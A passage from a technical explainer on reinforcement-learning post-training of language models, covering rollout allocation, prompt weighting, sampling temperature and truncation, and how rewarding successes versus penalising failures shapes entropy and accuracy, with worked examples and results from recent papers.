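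Dynamic sampling can reduce the number of training steps without reducing total computation, because it requires extra generation. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training much, because a synchronised batch has to wait for its longest outputs anyway. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their version of dynamic sampling on Qwen3-14B with 64 GPUs. It generated three times as many rollouts per step as plain GRPO, and each step took 1.8 times as long. They also compared how many rollouts the two methods needed to reach a target accuracy, using four Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters at two group sizes each. In all eight settings, dynamic sampling either needed more rollouts than plain GRPO or never reached the target. For the smallest model with groups of 128, it needed 42 million rollouts, compared with 16 million for plain GRPO.

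The filter discards groups whose outputs all receive the same reward. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty, since very hard and very easy prompts seldom pass the filter. Plain GRPO already has this bias. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update, so replacing them with fresh prompts makes the expected update larger without changing its direction.

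*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about step 75. It suggests that the filter may remove the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. But *DAPO*'s filter keeps or discards whole groups of answers, so the experiment may have tested something other than that filter.

### Giving some prompts more rollouts

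*Reinforce-Ada* gives harder prompts more rollouts. At a success rate of 0.01, going from 8 rollouts to 64 raises the chance of a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, from 8% to 47%. But the same 64 rollouts, split evenly across eight equally hard prompts, would produce more mixed groups on average (0.62 against 0.47). The gain therefore has to come from taking rollouts away from prompts that don't need them.

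Unequal allocation can itself introduce bias. If the program stops sampling a prompt as soon as one rollout succeeds, a prompt with a 10% success rate will have an average fraction correct of about 26%. The group mean then overestimates the success rate on average and is no longer a neutral baseline.

A program can instead run a few trial rollouts on each prompt before deciding how to allocate the rest. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) uses the trials to estimate success rates, then allocates the remaining rollouts to the prompts where one more is most likely to help, allowing for diminishing returns. Pilot-Commit, a method from Kim and colleagues, samples three times as many prompts as it will train on. It drops those with a trial success rate below 0.125 or above 0.75 and uses the remaining rollouts on the others. With groups of 64 or 128, plain GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts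 as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy. With groups of 16, where the trials took up three quarters of all rollouts instead of half, the ratio was 1.3 to 1.4 for two of the models and about 1 for the other two.

The exact limits mattered little. Removing the upper limit gave similar final accuracy, while removing the lower limit or raising it to 0.375 slightly lowered it. Permanently removing prompts that the model solved in every trial cut the rollouts per step by 23% and left accuracy unchanged. In a separate GRPO run, 81% of prompts fully solved in one pass through the data were still fully solved in the next.

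However, Pilot-Commit uses prompts faster than GRPO. In 1,000 steps, it went through its data about 6.2 times, compared with 1.5 times for GRPO, and GRPO reached higher accuracy per prompt used. Pilot-Commit therefore looks less attractive when good prompts are scarcer than computing power.

### How the algorithm weights easy and hard prompts

The algorithm also determines how much each prompt counts. For all the methods below, the expected update from a prompt is $w(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate and $w(p)$ is a weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares the weights of existing methods with that of its own method, MaxRL, which divides each advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same three formulas for the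 weights, which hold for very large groups.

| Method | Weight | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | What the updates raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | average of $p$ |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 10.1 | 2 | 3.3 | average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ |
| MaxRL | $1/p$ | 100 | 2 | 1.1 | average of $\log p$ |

REINFORCE maximises the average success rate, so raising one prompt from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another from 50% to 51%. MaxRL uses the logarithm of the success rate, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. For hard prompts, GRPO's objective lies between the two, and going from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51%. But GRPO's weight rises again for easy prompts, so a prompt solved 90% of the time gets more weight than one solved half the time.

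MaxRL's objective connects RL to supervised training. When only one output is right, the expected RL push is $p(1-p)$, and multiplying it by $1/p$ gives $1-p$, the SFT push. Without a baseline, MaxRL averages the log-probability gradients of only the successful rollouts, which amounts to an SFT step on the model's own correct answers.

Small groups reduce these differences, because in most groups for a hard prompt every output gets the same reward. With eight rollouts, the effective weights at the three success rates are about 2.6, 1.9 and 2.3 for GRPO, and 6.8, 2.0 and 1.1 for MaxRL. GRPO with groups of eight is therefore much closer to REINFORCE in practice than its formula suggests. Larger groups bring MaxRL closer to its stated objective, whereas for REINFORCE they mainly reduce noise.

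The MaxRL experiments support weighting hard prompts more heavily. In one experiment, a 3-million-parameter model learned to navigate mazes from a set of one million. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze did better than REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline and 128 rollouts, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained for 1,000 steps with groups of 16, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. When a perfect verifier could pick out a correct answer from several attempts, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than the GRPO models.

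Heavily weighting rare successes is risky, though, if the verifier makes mistakes. If it wrongly accepts one in a hundred answers to a prompt the model cannot solve, a $1/p$ weight magnifies those false successes as much as it would real ones.

### Group size against number of prompts

With a fixed amount of compute, sampling more outputs per prompt means using fewer prompts per step or training for fewer steps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study this trade-off in *IsoCompute Playbook*. Most of their runs used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, with an easy set of problems that it solved 30% to 60% of the time and a hard set that it solved at most 6.25% of the time.

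The best group size grew with the budget and then levelled off. Training with small groups improved performance quickly but plateaued at a lower level. With 32 prompts per step on the easy set, increasing the group size beyond 512 rollouts, up to 2,048, gave no further improvement. Varying the group size changed the reward on easy problems by 9.2%, while varying the number of prompts per step changed it by only 1.9%. On hard problems the two effects were similar, at 3.1% and 2.2%. Larger groups also worked better at high budgets with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though the best size varied.

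Cheng and colleagues attribute the advantage of large groups to interference between prompts, in which an update that helps with one problem can harm performance on another. With the same amount of computation, groups of 8 outputs left more problems with success rates near zero than groups of 128 did. In theory, small groups and more steps would be better if prompts did not share parameters.

The best groups were smaller on the hard set, even though the formula for mixed groups implies that harder prompts need larger groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that getting 95% of the update a very large group would give takes 11 rollouts at a success rate of 0.5 but 69 at 0.05. Their calculation is for one prompt, however, and a training run has to divide its budget among many. On hard problems, very large groups spend most of their rollouts on prompts that stay unsolved, while smaller groups leave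 more of the budget for updates on prompts the model already solves occasionally. The best size also depends on the goal, since larger groups did better on the hard set when Cheng and colleagues measured whether at least one of four attempts succeeded.

They advise choosing the group size according to the compute budget, using the smallest number of prompts per step that trains stably, and putting the rest into more steps. The size of the training set limits how large the groups can usefully be. With 500 problems instead of 6,000, groups of 256 worked best and groups of 512 led to overfitting. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found the same dependence on budget in 7-billion-parameter models with groups of 4 to 32. Models trained with groups of 32 learned most from a given number of distinct samples, but smaller groups worked better when compute was limited.

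### Training on part of a group

A program can also generate a large group of rollouts and compute the update from only some of them, which reduces the compute the update needs. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) keeps the subset whose rewards vary most. When rewards are 0 or 1, this subset has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or as close to equal as the group allows.

Keeping only a subset of the outputs changes how prompts are weighted as well as the amount of computation. If every kept subset is half right and half wrong, and the program computes advantages within it, then $\sigma$ is always 0.5 and the prompt's weight becomes $1/(2p(1-p))$. The weight is about 50 at a success rate of 0.01, 2 at 0.5 and 5.6 at 0.9, so very easy prompts gain weight along with very hard ones. The updates then raise the average log-odds of success instead of the average success rate. Hard prompts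 often produce too few successes to fill half the subset, which weakens the effect.

*DARTS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects rollouts by length. The longest rollout for a prompt can be more than ten times the average length, and the whole batch may have to wait for it. The method starts more rollouts than it needs and keeps mostly the shortest finished ones, plus a few of the longest. Together with scheduling changes, this made training up to 1.77 times faster without lowering the model's performance.

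Selecting rollouts by length shifts the baseline. Suppose half of all rollouts for a prompt are correct, but seven of the eight kept are correct because short answers tend to be right. A long correct answer then has an advantage of 0.125 instead of 0.5, and a long wrong answer has −0.875 instead of −0.5. If short answers tend to be wrong, the baseline falls and long correct answers get a larger advantage. *DARTS* presents this as a way to discourage padding while preserving useful reasoning. Because of the selection, the update also no longer estimates the gradient of average reward under the model's own distribution.

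### What temperature and truncation do to the rollouts

Before the softmax, a sampling program can divide every logit by a *temperature* $T$. A temperature below 1 concentrates the probabilities on likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads them out. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the $k$ likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities reach a threshold such as 0.95. The earlier model, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for A, B and C and only B correct, shows the effect on a group of four:

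| Sampling | A | B | C | Chance that four draws include B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 26% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 59% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 73% |
| Top-k with $k=2$ | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 63% |

A higher temperature helps here because the right answer is not the most likely one. In a long output, though, the temperature applies to every token, and many small deviations can ruin a solution. Truncation with top-k sampling removes unlikely mistakes, but it would also have removed C if C had been the right answer.

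Truncation also affects the update because the sampler draws from the truncated probabilities, while the trainer usually computes log-probability gradients from the full ones. The rollouts are then no longer on-policy, and the baseline no longer cancels. With $k=2$, the average log-probability gradient over the sampled answers is the sampler's probabilities minus the model's, (+0.08, +0.02, −0.10), whereas exact sampling would give zero. Adding a positive constant to every advantage therefore pushes C down and makes the model more certain, while adding a negative constant pushes C up.

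Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) prove in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that, to first order, a positive constant lowers entropy and a negative one raises it for every sampler that favours likely tokens more than the model does. Sampling at a temperature above 1 reverses both effects if the training update does not account for it.

Advantages within a group add up to zero, but many training programs give every token equal weight, so long rollouts count for more and the average advantage over tokens can be nonzero. If a correct answer of 100 tokens has advantage +0.5 and a wrong one of 300 tokens has −0.5, the average is −0.25, which acts as a constant offset. Long answers fail more often, so the offset is usually negative and entropy usually drifts up.

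Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on outputs sampled with $k=20$ and a top-p threshold of 0.95, while the trainer used the untruncated probabilities. When they counted answers that ran over the length limit as failures, accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% by step 25 and to zero by step 50. Leaving the over-length answers out of the update drove entropy down instead. With exact sampling, the two rules gave nearly the same entropy in 15-step runs. In a ten-step test of the same mismatch on a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3%. It rose to 84.2% when the trainer used the same truncated probabilities as the sampler, and to 84.0% with exact sampling. Part of that rise may be recovery, because the starting checkpoint had already trained for 20 steps with the mismatch.

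The standard correction for off-policy samples multiplies each token's update by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, but it does not help much here. In the small example, this ratio is 0.9 for both A and B, so the correction shrinks the drift by a tenth without changing its direction. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also derives that, for top-k sampling in general, the ratio equals the total probability of the kept tokens. That total averaged 0.99 in the 2-billion-parameter runs, and the correction left 98% of the difference in entropy between the two rules for over-length answers.

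The solution is to make the sampler's and trainer's distributions match. The trainer can restrict its softmax to the tokens that the sampler kept, as Microsoft did for its model MAI-Thinking-1. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes this method but uses the simpler approach of sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. If the sampler uses another temperature, the trainer can divide its logits by that temperature. Wang and colleagues surveyed training software and technical reports and found an uncorrected mismatch in 7 of the 55 entries that disclosed how they sampled during training.

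### Tests of temperature during training

No single temperature has proved best. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a temperature of 1.2 made the early phase of a long run more stable. *Technical Report* (2025) found that temperatures up to 0.8 might help early exploration in training on the Q programming language, but that much higher ones harmed stability. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that the traditional setting of 0.6 could make training fail for coding models, while Qwen3 trained stably even at 1.8 and did best with a low temperature at first and a high one later.

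The failures at 0.6 occurred when the outputs were less varied at the start of training than they would normally be at the end. This suggests choosing the temperature by measuring how varied a model's rollouts are, since the same temperature can produce very different amounts of variety in two models. The best temperature may also change during a run. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) warns that the ranking of temperatures can flip during training, and proposes sampling each prompt at several temperatures at once. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) trained at 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 and calculated, for each rollout, the temperature that would have made it most likely. These temperatures clustered around different values for rollouts with positive and negative advantages, so a well-chosen temperature could produce more rollouts with positive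 advantages.

Raising the temperature can also make prompts usable that dynamic sampling would discard. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) raises it for prompts that the model always solves, until some rollouts fail and the rewards within the group differ. The method needs an upper limit on temperature, because the number of such prompts keeps growing and their temperatures would otherwise keep rising.

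Lowering the sampling temperature can help when the sampler runs on old parameters. In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, Pan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school mathematics and refreshed the sampler only every 192 updates. All three runs with a sampling temperature of 1 collapsed shortly before the first refresh. All three runs at 0.8 were stable, with the trainer still at 1 and the probability ratios corrected for the difference. They ended as accurate as runs at temperature 1 with a refresh every 96 updates. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.6 gave no further protection, and cooled runs without the correction still collapsed.

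### Choosing which pairs people judge

When rewards come from human comparisons, judging is often the expensive part. Comparing two nearly identical answers gives the reward model little information, much as a group of outputs with the same reward gives the policy no learning signal. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) generated 16 answers per prompt with Gemma 9B, a 2024 model from Google, and selected the pair most worth judging.

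The reward model has 100 small additional networks that each predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The program picks the pair on which these predictions vary most. If all 100 networks put the odds at fifty-fifty, the variance is zero, so the program passes over that pair even though the predicted preference is evenly split. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

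With fewer than 20,000 judgements, this method matched a conventional one that used 200,000. The conventional method collected all its comparisons from the original model before training began, whereas the new one updated both models after every 64 judgements. The tenfold reduction therefore comes from both selecting the pairs and using fresh outputs. Updating continuously with random pairs also did much better than the conventional method, but not as well as updating with selected pairs. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the judgements in place of people, so the reduction may be different with human judges. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at one million judgements, by extending the fitted curves well beyond their data.

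## Weighting successful outputs against failed ones

Successes and failures in a group change the model's probabilities differently. In the running example, the model answers A, B or C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows the effect of one update on a single sampled answer, with a step size of 1 and an advantage of +1 for a reward or −1 for a penalty.

| Update | A | B | C | Entropy |
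|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Reward A | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Reward B | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Penalise A | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| Penalise C | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

A reward raises the probability of the sampled answer. A penalty lowers that answer's logit by one minus its probability and raises every other answer's logit by that answer's own probability, so the lost probability goes mainly to answers the model already favoured. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive this pattern for single tokens and argue that it has two advantages. The model shifts towards the alternatives it already considered most likely, and a penalty barely affects tokens it is nearly certain of, such as the ordinary grammar in a wrong solution.

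However, the most likely alternative gains more than its proportional share of the probability taken from a penalised output. Penalising C moves its probability to A and lowers B from 0.20 to 0.14, even though the model never sampled B. This is harmful if B is the only correct answer. The model samples C only one time in ten, so penalties on A outweigh this effect on average, but the update from a single group can still make the correct answer less likely.

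The entropy column shows that rewarding a common answer or penalising a rare one lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare answer or penalising a common one raises it. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same four effects in real training runs after changing the weight of the most likely or least likely fifth of the tokens in successes and in failures.

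GRPO gives the rarer outcome in a group the larger advantage. If one rollout in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. If seven succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. Successes and failures have equal total weight, 2.65 each in these examples, but the rarer outcome has more effect on the success rate. When most outputs fail, the failures' log-probability gradients nearly cancel one another, so at a success rate of one in eight, the successes account for about seven eighths of the increase in that rate. At a success rate of seven in eight, the failures account for that share instead.

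### Two right answers

Suppose now that B and C are both right. The average reward is 0.3, and the expected push on each logit is the answer's probability times its advantage: −0.21 for A, +0.14 for B and +0.07 for C. The verifier treats B and C alike, but the model samples B twice as often, so B gets twice the push. Following the expected updates in very small steps gives this path:

| Success rate | B | C | Ratio of B to C | Entropy |
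|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.16 | 2.7 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.07 | 14 | 0.30 |

C's probability rises at first, while A still has probability to lose, and then falls below its starting value. If training continued indefinitely, B's probability would approach 1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the probabilities move but not the path they follow.

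SFT on equal numbers of B and C answers would instead push A by −0.7, B by +0.3 and C by +0.4, favouring the rarer answer until B and C are equally likely. SFT settles at the proportions in its data, whereas expected-reward RL gives no extra reward for keeping more than one right answer. In a real model, B and C might be two ways of solving a problem. Under RL, a rare method can still overtake a common one if it succeeds more often, but when both are equally reliable, RL favours the more common one.

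### Why entropy usually falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a formula for how one update changes entropy. For a small learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(y),\ \pi(y)\, A(y)\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of output $y$ and $A(y)$ is its advantage. The covariance is positive when likely outputs tend to have high advantages, and entropy then falls. With B and C right, the covariance at the start is −0.099, so entropy rises. If A were the only right answer, every advantage would change sign and entropy would fall at the same rate.

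The formula assumes that every output has its own logit, which isn't true of a neural network. Even so, when Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the measured covariance and the fall in entropy followed very similar curves. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger for easy prompts than for hard ones. Li and colleagues reach a similar result without assuming separate logits. They also explain why GRPO loses entropy even though its advantages average zero. Qwen3-4B-Base was consistently more confident in its successes than in its failures, so the updates that lowered entropy outweighed those that raised it.

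Most of the drop in entropy comes early in training. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, for 2,400 steps each. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. Accuracy $R$ closely followed the curve $R = -a e^{H} + b$, where $H$ is entropy and the constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to each model. When fitted to only the first 36 steps, the curve predicted the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point.

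If the curve continued to hold, accuracy could never exceed $b - a$, its value at zero entropy. But the fit does not show that low entropy causes the plateau. A model becomes more certain of the right answers as it learns them, so entropy would fall as accuracy rose even if low entropy did no harm. Cui and colleagues note that other models and off-policy training have shown different patterns. Low entropy is more worrying when the model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this miscalibration worsens as entropy collapses.

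### Training on successes or failures alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2024 model, on 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with eight rollouts per problem. They compared updating it on only the successful rollouts, only the failed ones, and both.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
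| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Failure-only training nearly matched GRPO on single attempts without reinforcing right answers. It also preserved the starting model's pass@256 on MATH, while success-only training lost almost six points. Entropy on test problems stayed near its starting level with failure-only training but dropped quickly with success-only training. The AIME differences at pass@256 are weaker evidence because the competition has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

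These results are puzzling because the two kinds of training should have the same effect on average. Suppose only B is right. Giving each success a reward of 1 and ignoring failures produces the expected push of (−0.14, +0.16, −0.02). Giving each failure −1 and ignoring successes produces the same expected push, because this only subtracts 1 from every reward, and subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the expected push.

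The gap must therefore come from something the average leaves out, and noise is a likely cause. Success-only training keeps updating on problems the model always solves, raising the probability of whichever correct answer the model happened to sample, much like the random walk that Williams described for rewards without a baseline. Failure-only training makes no updates on those problems. Another possible cause is that Zhu and colleagues made several updates from each batch, so the later ones used slightly outdated rollouts. Their comparison does not separate the effects of these two causes.

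The advantage of failure-only training also does not carry over to every model. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models, using DAPO as the method that trains on both kinds of rollout. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, failure-only training only matched DAPO at pass@32. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the model did not improve steadily under failure-only training and eventually produced garbled text, because the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. Success-only training taught the same model to guess answers without working them out. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, training on either kind of rollout alone damaged the model's reasoning.

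Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, got better results with that last model. On four test sets unlike the training data, training on failures only raised its average score from 59.8% to 64.7%, as did training on both successes and failures. Training on successes only raised it to 61.3%. Mu, Zeng and colleagues stopped each run when performance levelled off, whereas Tang and colleagues saw the damage grow as training continued, which may explain part of the disagreement.

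Mu and colleagues computed GRPO's advantages before removing either the successful or the failed rollouts, which also changes how much each prompt influences training. Prompts that the model nearly always solves lose most of their influence when failures are removed, as do the hardest prompts when successes are removed. Some of the difference between training only on successes and training only on failures may therefore come from a different mix of prompts.

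### Changing the balance

A milder option keeps both kinds of rollout and changes their relative weight. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of one kind by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The course of training depended mainly on the ratio of the two weights, and giving successes half the weight of failures worked best on held-out problems. Weighting successes more heavily raised the training reward faster but lowered entropy and shortened the answers.

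The best ratio varies by task, and the ranking can reverse with the measure of performance. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer open-ended medical questions, counting a rollout as a success if its reward was at or above the group's average. On one of two test sets, a ratio of 1 to 5 gave the best scores for similarity to reference answers. On the other, a language model rated answer quality at 0.54 after failure-only training, 0.65 after GRPO and 0.78 after success-only training.

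Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, multiplied or divided the advantages of successful outputs by ten. Dividing them raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@16 on MATH from 90.3% to 92.8%. Multiplying them made entropy fall fastest and lowered accuracy when the model had many attempts.

Giving successful outputs less weight also raised entropy, so the improvement might have come from more random outputs. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained another model with ordinary GRPO and a bonus for high entropy, tuning the bonus until the model's entropy was about the same (0.758, compared with 0.742). That model often produced repetitive text and did worse than plain GRPO, with a pass@1 of 75.8% instead of 76.5% and a pass@16 of 88.4% instead of 90.3%. Raising entropy is therefore not enough by itself, because it matters which outputs gain probability.

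In the running example's earlier group of A, A, A and B, where only B is right, C's logit did not move. If reweighting cuts B's advantage to a tenth of its size, the advantages add up to a negative number instead of zero. Every logit then gets an extra upward push in proportion to its probability, and C's logit rises by 0.04. This helps if C is another right answer that the model has not yet sampled.

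But the same extra push also goes to wrong answers. If the group is A, B, C and C, the logit of A rises by 0.13, slightly more than that of B, even though A failed. The penalties on C free up probability, and most of it goes to A because A is already the most likely answer. Yu and colleagues warn that this is a danger late in training, when the model may be very confident in a wrong answer. Among their runs that used identical settings and gave successes less weight, one stayed stable and another collapsed after about step 78. In the collapsed run, the number of problems on which every rollout failed eventually passed 110.

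### How an update spreads to similar outputs

Because outputs share parameters, rewarding or penalizing one also affects others. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) expresses the change in any output's log-probability as a sum over the training rollouts. Each rollout's contribution depends on its reward, the push on its tokens and its similarity to that output. The similarity has two parts, one based on the network's final internal features and the other on how those features respond to parameter changes.

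The features are much alike. Between different samples, their average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When all these similarities are positive, the feature-based part of an update that rewards a token in one context raises that token more than any other in every context, even where it doesn't fit. The sampled token is usually one to which the model already gave a high probability, so such updates make the model more confident in general. Tomihari offers this as an explanation for the loss of variety in RL. The other part of the similarity depends more on context and can counteract the effect, so the size of the net effect is unclear.

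Penalties spread in the same way. A failure often shares most of its steps with a success, so penalizing the failure can also make the success less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, using three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each mathematics problem, they sampled eight rollouts, made one GRPO update, measured the change in the log-probability of the correct rollouts, and then reset the model. The log-probability barely rose on some problems and fell on others. When they repeated the update without the failures, the gains were much larger, often several times as large.

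The failed outputs on the affected problems were often nearly right, and some had the correct answer in the wrong format. The theory predicts this, because penalising a token in a failed output does more harm to a correct output when the network's features at that token are similar to its features at a token in the correct output.

Still, removing the failures altogether lowered average accuracy by 1.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. This is consistent with the first result, because the probability of a few sampled solutions can fall while the total probability of all correct solutions rises. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on the tokens that did the most harm, and accuracy improved for models of up to 3 billion parameters.

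Penalizing a failed output can also lower the probability of correct outputs that do not resemble it, as when the penalty on C lowered B. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and described it for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, often written by another model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that both answers can become less likely during such training, and that the model becomes more prone to repeating itself. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), the effect occurs when the model already assigns the rejected answer a very low probability.

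Rollouts from the current model are seldom that unlikely, so squeezing is less of a risk in on-policy RL. The risk grows when rollouts come from an older copy of the model, and some risk remains even with fresh rollouts because a long output usually contains a few unlikely tokens. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analyses training collapse in models that use search tools. According to its theory, the most harmful failures are those to which the model assigned low probability and those that resemble correct outputs.

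### Signs of trouble and possible adjustments

The average reward can keep rising while a run goes wrong, so it helps to log entropy, answer length, the share of prompts on which every rollout fails, and the log-probability of correct rollouts before and after an update. Reading some of the outputs also helps.

| Sign | Likely cause | Possible adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy drops quickly and held-out accuracy levels off | Rewards for already likely outputs dominate | Give successes less weight |
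| Entropy climbs and the text becomes repetitive or garbled | Penalties, or an entropy bonus, are too strong | Give successes more weight, or reduce the bonus |
| Late in the run, more prompts have no successes | Penalties are raising a common wrong answer | Restore the weight of successes |
| Correct rollouts become less likely after an update | Failures closely resemble successes | Check the answer format, and soften penalties on shared steps |
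| Answers shrink to bare guesses | Rewards reinforce lucky guesses | Include failures again |

The traditional ways of keeping entropy up work poorly here. Cui and colleagues tried an entropy bonus with several coefficients. Those of 0.001 or less had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005, entropy was stable but accuracy was no better than with other methods. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that a higher sampling temperature only delays the fall in entropy, and that giving uncertain tokens extra weight often fails to prevent it.

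Restricting updates on a small number of tokens worked better. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the 0.02% of tokens that contributed most to the covariance had an average contribution of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues either left a few of these high-covariance tokens out of the update or applied a KL penalty only to them. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with the tokens left out, and 52.2% with the KL penalty. Qwen2.5-7B gained about two points.

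Another adjustment changes *clipping*, the rule in PPO and GRPO that stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%, since the model generated the batch. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise only to about 0.012, while one at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, so rare tokens in successful outputs gain little probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this upper limit lowers entropy, while the limit on penalties raises it. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, the higher limit helped early on, but training later became unstable, and the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 47.2%.

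Li and colleagues control entropy throughout training by choosing which rollouts enter the update. When entropy is below a target range, they leave out rollouts with positive advantages, and when it is above the range, they leave out those with negative advantages. The best schedule started with high entropy and gradually lowered it slightly. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter baseline, and its pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 50% higher than without the method. Training also continued to improve the model for up to four times as long.

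Weights can also change automatically during a run, but two proposed rules can change them in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues multiply the advantages of successes by a factor that grows with the average reward, so successes count for less at first and regain their weight as the model improves. On MATH, this rule alone raised pass@1 from 76.5% to 77.6% and pass@256 from 95.0% to 97.0%. Zeng and colleagues make the weight of successes proportional to the current entropy, within fixed limits. In a typical run, reward rises while entropy falls, so the first rule gives successes more weight as training proceeds and the second gives them less.

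## Dividing one reward among the tokens of an output

A verifier scores a whole rollout, but an update changes the probabilities of individual tokens. SFT has a separate target at every position, namely the next token of the reference. In basic GRPO, all the tokens of a rollout $y$ share one advantage $A$, so the rollout contributes

$$A\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

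Suppose a model has to work out 16/64 + 1/2, and a group consists of these two rollouts:

| First step | Second step | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the 6s, so 16/64 = 1/4 | 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Divide top and bottom by 16, so 16/64 = 1/4 | 1/4 + 1/2 = 2/6 | 0 | −0.5 |

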